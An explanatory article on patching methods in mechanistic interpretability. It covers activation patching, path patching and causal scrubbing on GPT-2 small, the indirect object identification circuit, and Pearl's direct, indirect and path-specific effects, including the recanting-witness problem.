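# Path patching and causal scrubbing: finding which computational paths carry a language model's behaviour

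## Transformers as networks of paths, and what patching does

Path patching and causal scrubbing are experimental methods for working out how a neural network arrives at its output. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. In both methods, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with values from a run on another input, and measures how much the output changes. Activation patching, the simpler technique behind both, replaces the values at a whole location in the network. Path patching replaces them only along chosen routes between locations, and causal scrubbing makes many replacements at once to test a hypothesis about what information each route carries. Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of most current language models.

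A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Many of the experiments use GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) describes it as having 117 million parameters in 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) lists GPT-2's dimensions: it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each token of a prompt as a vector of 768 numbers. That vector starts as the sum of the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and a second vector for the token's position. Each of the 12 layers then modifies it in turn. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last token into 50,257 logits, one score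 for each possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one.

### The residual stream

Transformers are convenient to take apart because their components add to these vectors and never overwrite them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. Every head and every MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Write x₀ for the starting vector, aₖ for the combined output of the heads in layer k, and mₖ for the output of that layer's MLP. The stream at the end of GPT-2 small is then

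x₁₂ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, derives the general form of this sum by unrolling the update that each layer makes. Whatever layer 2 adds is still in the total when layer 9 takes its input, unless a component in between removes it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

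Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of that token and each earlier one, and a softmax turns these dot products into attention weights. The head then uses the weights to average the values, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at the current token. An earlier component can therefore influence a head in two ways: through the query or key input, it changes where the head attends, and through the value input, it changes what the head copies from there. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and an analyst can treat each one as a separate unit because the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that this sum is equivalent to the usual textbook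 description, in which the layer concatenates the heads' averaged values and multiplies them by one large matrix.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix.

Layer normalisation complicates the sum. Before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding, the model rescales the stream vector to a standard size. Most of that operation folds into the neighbouring weight matrices, except for a scaling factor that depends on the whole vector. Barez and colleagues treat this factor as a constant for any fixed input. That is a reasonable approximation, but a change in one component's output also changes the scale that the next component applies to all the other terms.

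Some newer designs drop the plain sum. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes one in which each attention or MLP layer receives a learned, weighted combination of all earlier outputs, so every connection has its own weight.

### Nodes, edges and paths

The input to a component is the sum of all earlier outputs, so each earlier component connects to it directly, however many layers lie between them. The model is therefore a graph whose nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the final logits, with an edge from each node to every later node that can take in its output. A path is a chain of edges, usually from the input to the logits. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher claims is responsible for some behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) still uses this graph for much newer models than GPT-2.

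The number of edges depends on how finely the model is divided into nodes. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) treats each attention layer and each MLP in a two-layer model as a single node. The first attention layer has one incoming edge, from the embedding, and each later node has one more than the node before it, up to five for the output. That makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 edges. If each head of GPT-2 small is a separate node, and its query, key and value inputs count separately, there are 28,512 possible edges between heads alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests all of them statistically and keeps 1,051, with a median distance of five layers between the two heads. Giving every token position its own copy of each node raises the total much further. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts an average of nearly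 600,000 edges in GPT-2 small for one family of one-sentence prompts.

Paths multiply faster than edges. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, showed this for image classifiers with the same additive structure. If block 1 computes f₁ and block 2 computes f₂, the output after two blocks is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

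and the input y₀ appears in it four times, once for each way of entering or skipping the two blocks. Every further block doubles the number, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths.

The same reasoning gives the number of paths through GPT-2 small at a single token position. At each of the 12 attention layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, which makes 13 options. At each of the 12 MLPs, it can go through the MLP or skip it. The product is 13^12 × 2^12, or about 9.5 × 10^16 paths. Checking a million of them every second would take about three thousand years. The true number of paths is higher, since this count ignores the three ways into each head and the routes that cross from one token to another.

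Probably only a small share of these paths matters for any one behaviour. Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer residual network. Each deletion removed half of all paths, but mostly caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. In a conventional network without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. They also found that most of the gradient during training came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. These were image models, and a path's gradient during training is not the same as its effect on a trained model's output, so the results are at most suggestive for language models.

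The function f₂ acts on the sum of y₀ and f₁(y₀). If f₂ is non-linear, this differs from applying it to each term and adding the results, so the formula also can't be read as a list of separate contributions that add up. Elhage and colleagues obtain a sum over paths for small transformers without MLPs, once they leave out layer normalisation and hold the attention weights fixed. In a full transformer, the paths are still well defined as routes, but the effect of one path can depend on what arrives by another.

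### The indirect object identification task

Much of the literature on paths returns to one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A short rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced most of the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Li and Subramani later used IOI as one of six tasks for comparing circuits in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models.

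The model's score was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, a difference of 3.56 means that the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The probability of the right name was only 49% on average, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference removes most of that noise. A component that makes all names more likely raises both logits, so its effect cancels out of the score.

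An experiment also needs a counterfactual input to supply the replacement values. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes Mary and John, along with the repeated name that made one answer right. Nothing in the new sentence makes Mary a likelier answer than John, so the logit difference between them should average close to zero.

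### Patching one site

A site is any place in the network where a researcher can swap activations (the values the network computes on a given input). Examples are the output of one head and the residual stream at a certain layer and token. If the site is the residual stream after layer 6 at the second "John", the experiment runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, with Mary and John, and record the logit difference.
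2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store the 768 numbers at the chosen site, which now sits at the token "Charlie".
3. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches the site, overwrite its value with the stored one and let the rest of the model continue as normal.
4. Record the new logit difference, and subtract it from the first to get the effect of the patch.
5. Repeat over many prompts and average, then move on to the next site.

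A large drop means that the site held information that differs between the two prompts and that the model uses for its answer. No drop means that this information did not matter at this site, or that the model also had it elsewhere. The prompts have to line up token for token, or the stored vector ends up in the wrong place, so Wang and colleagues chose only single-token names. Everything after the site computes with the new value, so the result alone does not show which route the change took to the logits.

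*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces patching to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of one variable's influence on another passes through a third. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2020, scoring individual neurons and attention heads by their causal effect. In papers from 2020 and 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a closely related operation called interchange intervention. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version they called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls facts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends avoiding the term "causal tracing" because people now use it both for Meng's procedure and for a broader class of methods.

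### What to put in place of an activation

Zero ablation, the crudest replacement, removes a component's output from the sum. But zero is arbitrary, and the rest of the network may rely on that output having a typical value. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation over a set of prompts. The average keeps what the prompts have in common and loses what varies between them, so the choice of prompts determines what the ablation removes. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts instead, separately for each template to preserve grammatical information. In some studies, the choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference. Li and Subramani used zero ablation,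 repeated their experiments with mean ablation, and reached the same conclusions.

Resampling uses the activation from another real input. The steps above do this with a counterfactual prompt that differs from the clean one only in the names, but a researcher can also draw the other input at random from the dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer paired prompts to zeros and means, partly because paired prompts allow precise control over what changes and partly because the patched network tends to stay closer to states that occur in normal use. Meng and colleagues instead made their corrupted input by adding random noise to the embeddings. The result is very sensitive to the amount of noise, and with slightly less the model can still produce the right answer.

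Patching can go in two directions. Noising, described above, puts counterfactual activations into a clean run to test whether a site is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts an activation from the clean run into a run on the sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, to test whether the clean value at that site is sufficient to restore the preference for Mary over John.

Noising and denoising can give different results on the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The counterfactual prompt is random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. Denoising only the head doesn't repair it, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Denoising only the neuron restores the prediction, because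 the neuron's clean value already reflects the clean words and the clean head. A researcher who only denoised would therefore find the neuron but miss the head.

Noising, in turn, can miss redundant components. If either of two heads can supply the answer by itself, noising one has no effect because the other still works, while denoising either restores the answer. Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 small, where other heads take over copying the name when the usual ones are knocked out. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually compensate only in part, so patching the original head tends to have a smaller effect rather than none.

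## Why patching a site cannot show which path carries a behaviour

Suppose a researcher patches the residual stream of GPT-2 small after layer 6 at the second "John" of the IOI prompt, and the logit difference falls. The patch replaces the token's starting vector along with everything that 72 heads and six MLPs had added to it. Every later component that takes input from this position then gets the new total, including any of the 72 heads in layers 7 to 12 that attend back to "John" from a later token. The drop is therefore the joint effect of all the routes through the site. Even counting only routes that stay at this token, the embedding of "John" can reach the site in 13^6 × 2^6, or about 309 million, ways.

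In the extreme case, we patch the residual stream at every token after layer 6, using its values from the counterfactual prompt. The later layers have no other input, so the output is the same as the model's output on the counterfactual prompt, whichever paths the model uses. This experiment measures the full difference in output between the two prompts and gives no information about paths.

Patching the output of a single head narrows the search but does not isolate a path. A change to a head in layer 6 of GPT-2 small can still reach up to 72 heads, seven MLPs and the unembedding. Patching also does not separate the routes into the head, because the head's activation on the other prompt already reflects everything that earlier layers computed on that prompt.

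### Three models with the same result

A made-up example with two components shows what information a single number can leave out. Component A outputs a number a, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Component B takes a as input and outputs b. The model's output y, which could be a logit difference, depends on a, b or both. The last three columns of the table give the drop in y from its clean value of 2.

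| Model | B computes | Output | Patch A everywhere | Patch only A→B | Patch only A→output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b = 2a | y = b | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | b = a | y = a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | b = 0 | y = 2a | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Patching A everywhere sets a to 0. B then recomputes its output from the new value, and y falls to 0 in all three models. To patch only A→B, the researcher gives B the value 0 but keeps the original a = 1 for the output. In model 2, b then becomes 0 and y becomes 1 + 0, a drop of 1.

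Heimersheim and Nanda call model 1 mediation, where A affects the output through B. They call model 2 amplification, where A affects the output directly and B also boosts A's signal. B can also work against A. If b = −a and y = 3a + b, patching A still lowers y from 2 to 0, but patching only A→B raises it to 3. The distinction matters when changing a language model, because deleting B removes the behaviour in model 1, halves it in model 2 and does nothing in model 3.

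Heimersheim and Nanda say that mediation and amplification look identical when one patches whole components. The table is an exception, because patching B as well would give drops of 2, 1 and 0. But this works only because A is B's sole input, and in a transformer B would have dozens. Suppose B instead copies another component, C, which also outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, so that b = c and y = 2a + b. Patching A then changes y by 2 and patching B changes it by 1, as in model 2, even though A and B are not connected. Patching the path A→B distinguishes the two cases, because its effect is 1 in model 2 and 0 here.

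The same ambiguity appears in the imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Replacing the embedding of "Peace" breaks the prediction, but either the head or the neuron in the next layer might need that embedding. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the separate paths to find out which. In a corrupted run, they would expect the clean paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron to be enough to restore the prediction.

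Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, point out that sets of paths can express strictly more than sets of nodes. Anyone who claims that a node matters can restate the claim in terms of the paths through it, but some claims about paths can't be restated in terms of nodes. In their example of a network with two layers, both layers matter, but the second makes no use of the first one's output. A list of important nodes would include both layers whether or not the second used the first one's output. This could happen in a real transformer if an attention layer takes its input from one subspace of the residual stream and the layer before it adds its output to a different one.

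### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians met the same problem in studies of people, and the definitions behind path patching come from their work. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect recovery directly or through aspirin. X is the treatment, where x means taking the drug and x* means not taking it, the reference condition. Z is aspirin intake and Y is recovery. Y(x) is the outcome a patient would have under treatment x, Z(x) is the amount of aspirin the patient would then take, and E is the average over patients.

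The total effect is the difference that an ordinary randomised trial measures:

TE = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)]

To isolate the direct effect, the researcher has to stop the drug from changing aspirin intake. One way is to give everybody the same dose z. Pearl calls the result the controlled direct effect:

CDE(z) = E[Y(x, z)] − E[Y(x*, z)]

The other way is to let each patient take the amount that they would have taken without the drug, which gives the natural direct effect:

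NDE = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]

A treatment's direct effect can differ depending on whether the mediator is held at a chosen value or at the value it would take without treatment. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug helps this patient if aspirin is held at a fixed dose above zero, but does nothing if aspirin is held at the patient's untreated dose, which is zero.

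Indirect effects are harder to define. Fixing the aspirin dose blocks the route through aspirin, but there is no variable to fix that would block the direct route. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin that they would have taken with it:

NIE = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

This is the natural indirect effect, and patching a site measures the same thing in a network. The prompt corresponds to the treatment, the activation at the site to aspirin intake, and the logit difference to the outcome. Noising fits the formula if x* is the clean prompt and x is the counterfactual one. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the natural indirect effect as the contribution of all pathways through a single mediator. The effect therefore combines these pathways by definition, and a more careful experiment on the same site wouldn't separate them.

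Direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that the total effect of going from x* to x equals the natural direct effect of that change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from x to x*. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the formula becomes TE = NDE + NIE. All three models in the table are linear. With A as the treatment and B as the mediator, the models have indirect effects of 2, 1 and 0 and direct effects of 0, 1 and 2, so the total effect is 2 in each model.

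### Two conventions for the natural indirect effect

In Pearl's definition of the indirect effect, the treatment stays at its reference value while the mediator changes. As Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain in a footnote, there is a second convention. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, calls Pearl's quantity the "pure" indirect effect, following Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. In this convention, the natural indirect effect is a comparison in which everyone receives the treatment:

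E[Y(x, Z(x))] − E[Y(x, Z(x*))]

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the clash by calling the two quantities the pure and the total natural indirect effect.

Pearl's and VanderWeele's indirect effects can differ as much as possible. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* uses an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks the disease together with them, but neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone. Suppose recovery is scored as 1 and no recovery as 0. Activating the proteins in an untreated patient leaves the score at 0, so Pearl's indirect effect is 0. Preventing the activation in a treated patient lowers the score from 1 to 0, so VanderWeele's is 1. The difference between the two effects is an interaction between the drug and the proteins.

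The name for a patching experiment depends on the convention and on which prompt counts as the reference. Ignoring the sign, the possibilities are as follows, where M is the patched component and "cf" is the counterfactual prompt.

| Experiment | Comparison | If the counterfactual prompt is the reference | If the clean prompt is the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Y(clean) and Y(clean, M(cf)) | VanderWeele's natural indirect effect | Pearl's natural indirect effect |
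| Denoising | Y(cf, M(clean)) and Y(cf) | Pearl's natural indirect effect | VanderWeele's natural indirect effect |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the counterfactual prompt as the reference and use VanderWeele's terms, so noising measures the natural indirect effect and denoising measures the pure indirect effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the clean prompt as the reference and use Pearl's definition, under which replacing a node's clean value with its counterfactual value also measures the natural indirect effect. The survey by Mueller and colleagues defines the indirect effect in the same way, by keeping the prompt and changing the mediator. These papers therefore use the same name for the same experiment but define it differently. A reader who takes Pearl's formula from one paper and the choice of reference from another will run the opposite experiment. It is safer to state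 which prompt the model runs on and which supplies the patch.

### Path-specific effects

A natural indirect effect covers every path through a mediator. Pearl's paper also defines the effect of a chosen set of paths. His example has four variables. X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. Suppose that the question is how much of X's effect on Y travels by the path X→Z→W→Y. Fixing Z or W would block this path, so both have to change. Pearl instead fixes the inputs that lie off the path. When W responds, it gets the new value of Z but the old value of X. When Y responds, it gets the new value of W but the old value of Z:

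PSE = E[Y(Z(x*), W(x*, Z(x)))] − E[Y(x*)]

The first term is a nested counterfactual. It combines the value of Z under x* with the value W would have if X were x* but Z were what it would be under x. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) proved that every path-specific effect has a formula of this kind, written only in terms of the unmodified model.

The formula gives −2, −1 and 0 for the three small models when A is Z, B is W and the clean prompt is the reference. Apart from the sign, these are the effects of patching A→B in the table.

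The same notation can split a total effect among all the paths in a graph. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) does this for a graph like Pearl's with an added direct edge from X to Y. There are four paths, and the analysis switches them from x to x* one at a time:

1. Start with every path at x: Y(x, Z(x), W(x, Z(x))).
2. Switch X→Y: Y(x*, Z(x), W(x, Z(x))).
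3. Switch X→Z→Y: Y(x*, Z(x*), W(x, Z(x))).
4. Switch X→Z→W→Y: Y(x*, Z(x*), W(x, Z(x*))).
5. Switch X→W→Y: Y(x*, Z(x*), W(x*, Z(x*))).

The difference between the averages of two successive lines is the effect of the path switched between them, and the four differences add up to the total effect. If the paths interact, switching them in a different order would divide the total differently.

Line 3 is a problem because Y receives Z(x*) directly, while the value of W in the same expression depends on Z(x). Z therefore has to take both the value it would have with the treatment and the value it would have without it.

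### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues named such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who tells one story and then changes it. A variable R is a recanting witness if a chosen path leads from the treatment to R, and both a chosen path and an excluded path lead from R to the outcome.

Their example concerns AIDS patients who take AZT. The drug can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. In this model, AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches do not. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if the use of antibiotics stayed as it would have been without AZT. That requires pneumonia to take its value with AZT on the direct route to survival, and its value without AZT on the route through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers requires only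 one value for headaches, the value without AZT, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

A recanting witness prevents researchers from identifying the effect, which means working it out uniquely from the data, however many patients they have. To see why, it helps to begin with a case that does work. If the unmeasured influences on the variables are independent of one another, and nothing else confounds the effect of X on Z, Pearl's natural direct effect reduces to

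NDE = Σ_z (E[Y | x, z] − E[Y | x*, z]) × P(z | x*)

The formula needs the average recovery for each combination of treatment and aspirin dose, and the share of untreated patients who take each dose. These numbers can come from different patients. When there is a recanting witness, the formula needs the relationship between the witness's two values in the same person, which averages over separate groups don't provide.

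Avin and colleagues proved this by constructing two populations that no experiment can distinguish. Each has three equal-sized groups of people, and the variable R responds to the treatment.

| Share of people | Population 1: R without and with treatment | Population 2: R without and with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0, then 1 | 1, then 1 |
| One third | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| One third | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

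In both populations, R is 1 for two thirds of people without treatment and for one third with it, so a trial gives the same result in each. But the treatment changes R for everyone in population 1 and for only a third of people in population 2.

The proof then adds a variable V that copies R, and an outcome Y that is 1 whenever R or V is 1, and otherwise 1 with probability 1/2. To find the effect of the treatment along R→V→Y, we keep the direct edge R→Y at its untreated value. Y then depends on the same person's R both with and without treatment. In population 1, one of these two values is always 1, so Y is always 1. In population 2, both values are 0 for the last group, so the average of Y is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Without any treatment, the average of Y is 5/6 in both populations. The path-specific effect is therefore 1/6 in population 1 and zero in population 2, even though every possible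 experiment on the variables gives identical results in the two populations.

Avin and colleagues also showed that, in models with independent unmeasured influences, experiments can identify every path-specific effect that has no recanting witness. They mention linear models as an exception, where the effect can be identified even with a recanting witness. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its edges, and averages are enough to estimate those coefficients.

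Outside these cases, researchers have to add assumptions. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without such assumptions. The trial might show how much aspirin a patient takes with the drug and without it, but no patient takes the drug together with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions for a path that bypasses the witness. One is that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds, such as one where a patient receives the drug and one where the same patient does not. This is hard to check because nobody observes both worlds at once.

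### Computing the variable twice

A transformer has this problematic structure nearly everywhere. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream carries information past every component, so earlier variables lie both on the path through each component and on the path around it. If we could experiment on a transformer only in the ways we can on a patient, we could not measure most of its path-specific effects.

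The difference is that a researcher can run the same network on the same prompt as often as necessary, set any activation, and record all the others. With its weights and prompt fixed, and no randomness in the computation, there are no unmeasured influences. For model 2, with b = a and y = a + b, the experiment goes like this:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and store A's output, a = 0.
2. Run the clean prompt and store A's output, a = 1.
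3. Compute B from the first value, which gives b = 0.
4. Compute the output from the second value of a and the new b, which gives y = 1 + 0 = 1.

A takes two values in one experiment, and both come from running the network, so there is nothing to estimate for this pair of prompts. Averaging over many pairs adds ordinary sampling error but not the identification problem. In the two populations of Avin and colleagues, the equivalent would be to observe each person both with and without the treatment and check whether R changes.

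Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. To keep track of the paths, they give each one its own copy of the shared computation and call the result a treeified graph.

In step 4, the output receives the clean value of a along with B's response to a different value. No single prompt produces that combination, so one can object that the number, though exact, describes a situation that never occurs. Pearl answers a similar question about people by noting that some real policies switch off a path without fixing any variable. If a law prevents employers from learning an applicant's gender, gender can still affect hiring through qualifications, but not directly. The closest equivalent in a network would be a change to the weights that stops B from using A's output. The mixed state is relevant to a researcher who wants to know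 what such an edit would do. It is less clear that it describes how the unedited model works, especially if later layers respond badly to inputs they never normally receive.

### What site-level patching is still good for

Site-level patching is still a sensible first step because it needs relatively few runs. The example IOI prompt has 14 tokens, so patching the residual stream after each of the 12 layers at each token takes 168 patched runs per pair of prompts. Testing the 28,512 possible connections between heads one by one would take about 170 times as many, even leaving out the MLPs and the separate token positions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream, moving on to smaller components, and using path patching last to test which of the remaining candidates interact.

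Patching the residual stream at each layer and token shows where a piece of information sits as the model processes the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the landmark's name, so only a patch there can have an effect. After the last layer, only a patch at the final token can change the prediction, because the vector there alone determines the next word. In between, the effect moves from the landmark's name to the final token, so attention heads in those layers must have moved the information.

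The grid of patching results can reduce the search to a few layers and two positions. It doesn't show which heads moved the information, or whether they copied the landmark's identity or something the MLPs had already computed from it, such as the city. What the grid measures also depends on the prompts. Changing "city" to "country" in "The Colosseum is in the city of" keeps the landmark the same, so the grid traces how the model selects which fact to recall.

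Sites with little effect are usually safe to drop at this stage, though two paths that work against each other can also produce a low score. If b = a and y = a − b, the output is 0 on both prompts and patching A leaves it at 0, but patching only A→B raises it to 1. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation is more plausible and would make a site look less important than the paths through it. A researcher who plans to test paths afterwards therefore has reason to set a fairly low threshold for dropping sites.

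## Patching the connection between two components

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate a head's direct effect on a later component from its effects through other heads. The researcher picks one attention head as the sender and one or more receivers, which can be inputs to later heads or the residual stream at the end of the model. The researcher then gives the receivers what the sender would have supplied on the counterfactual prompt and measures how much the logit difference changes.

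### The four forward passes

For each pair of prompts, the model runs four times:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run the clean prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its value from run 1 and every other head's output held at its value from run 2. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation compute as usual from whatever reaches them. Store the values that the receivers would have taken.
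4. Run the clean prompt a last time. Set only the receivers to the stored values, let everything after them respond normally, and record the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They call holding the other heads at their clean outputs "freezing". Without it, the change in the sender would also reach the receiver through any head in between. A frozen head gives its clean output whatever its input, so the change can't pass through it. Run 4 unfreezes the other heads and returns the sender to its clean value. The experiment therefore restricts the route from sender to receiver, but the receiver can then affect the answer by any route.

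Because the MLPs are not frozen, the "direct" effect here includes paths through MLPs as well as the single edge from sender to receiver. Suppose the sender outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Between the sender and the receiver, an MLP adds two times the sender's output to the stream, and another head adds three times the sender's output. On the clean prompt, the receiver gets 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. In run 3, the sender's and MLP's terms fall to 0 and the frozen head's term stays at 3, so the receiver gets 0 + 0 + 3 = 3. Replacing only the sender's term would have given 0 + 2 + 3 = 5.

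The number of routes this adds depends on the sender's layer. Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the last layer of GPT-2 small is layer 11. Three MLPs lie between head 9.6 and the final residual stream, and a path can go through or skip each one, which makes 2³ = 8 routes. A head in layer 0 has 12 MLPs after it, which makes 4,096 routes. *HydraHead* (2026) describes a stricter version that substitutes only what the upstream head itself sends to the downstream head.

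Wang and colleagues left the MLPs unexplained because only attention heads move information between tokens, which is central to the IOI task. But knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any one of the other 11 had little effect, while knocking out all 11 together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. The effects measured by path patching include some of the MLPs' contribution but don't show which MLP it comes from.

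### Choosing the receiver

If the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures a head's direct effect on the logits. Run 4 is then unnecessary, because run 3 has already computed the only remaining steps, the last layer normalisation and the unembedding.

The query, key and value inputs of a later head can each serve as the receiver. Patching into the query tests whether the sender affects where the head attends from the current token. Patching into the key at an earlier token tests whether the sender affects how strongly the head attends to that token. Patching into the value leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it tests whether the sender affects what the head copies.

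The receiver also determines which tokens to search for senders. Because the other heads are frozen, they can't carry the sender's change to another token, so the sender has to act at the same token as the receiver. A head's query is computed at the token where the head adds its output, and its keys and values are computed at the tokens it attends to. A search therefore reaches earlier words by patching into keys and values.

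In some newer models, several heads share the same keys, so overwriting a key affects all of them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) addresses this in an image-and-text model where groups of four heads share keys. To patch one head's keys, it recomputes only that head's attention scores to the image, using the head's own query and the keys from the other input. This replaces the keys entirely and does not isolate one sender's contribution to them, but path patching into a shared key would also affect every head that uses it.

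### Following the IOI circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues used the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and first patched each head's direct path to the logits at the last token, "to". Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally support "Mary". Patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly raised it.

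Path patching shows that a head matters for a receiver but not what the head does, so each step of the search needed further experiments. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so the researchers called them Name Mover Heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their logits, so the researchers called them Negative Name Mover Heads. These heads may make the prediction less confident, which would limit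 the model's loss when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" more than "John". The Name Movers' values seemed to contain just the names, and their key at "Mary" comes too early in the sentence to hold much information about the task, so the researchers patched paths into their queries at "to". This singled out heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four paths at once made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four are called the S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

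An S-Inhibition Head could tell the Name Movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from altered sentences. From a baseline of 3.55, reversing only the information about position lowered the logit difference to −0.99. Reversing only the information about the name lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16. The results roughly fit the formula

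logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if its signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. The name variable is 0 if the signal refers to an unrelated name. Position has more than twice the weight.

This experiment patched whole head outputs because path patching ignores some interactions among receivers. If the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0 are both receivers, run 4 sets them to values computed while all the other heads were frozen, so the query of 10.0 can't respond to the change in 9.9.

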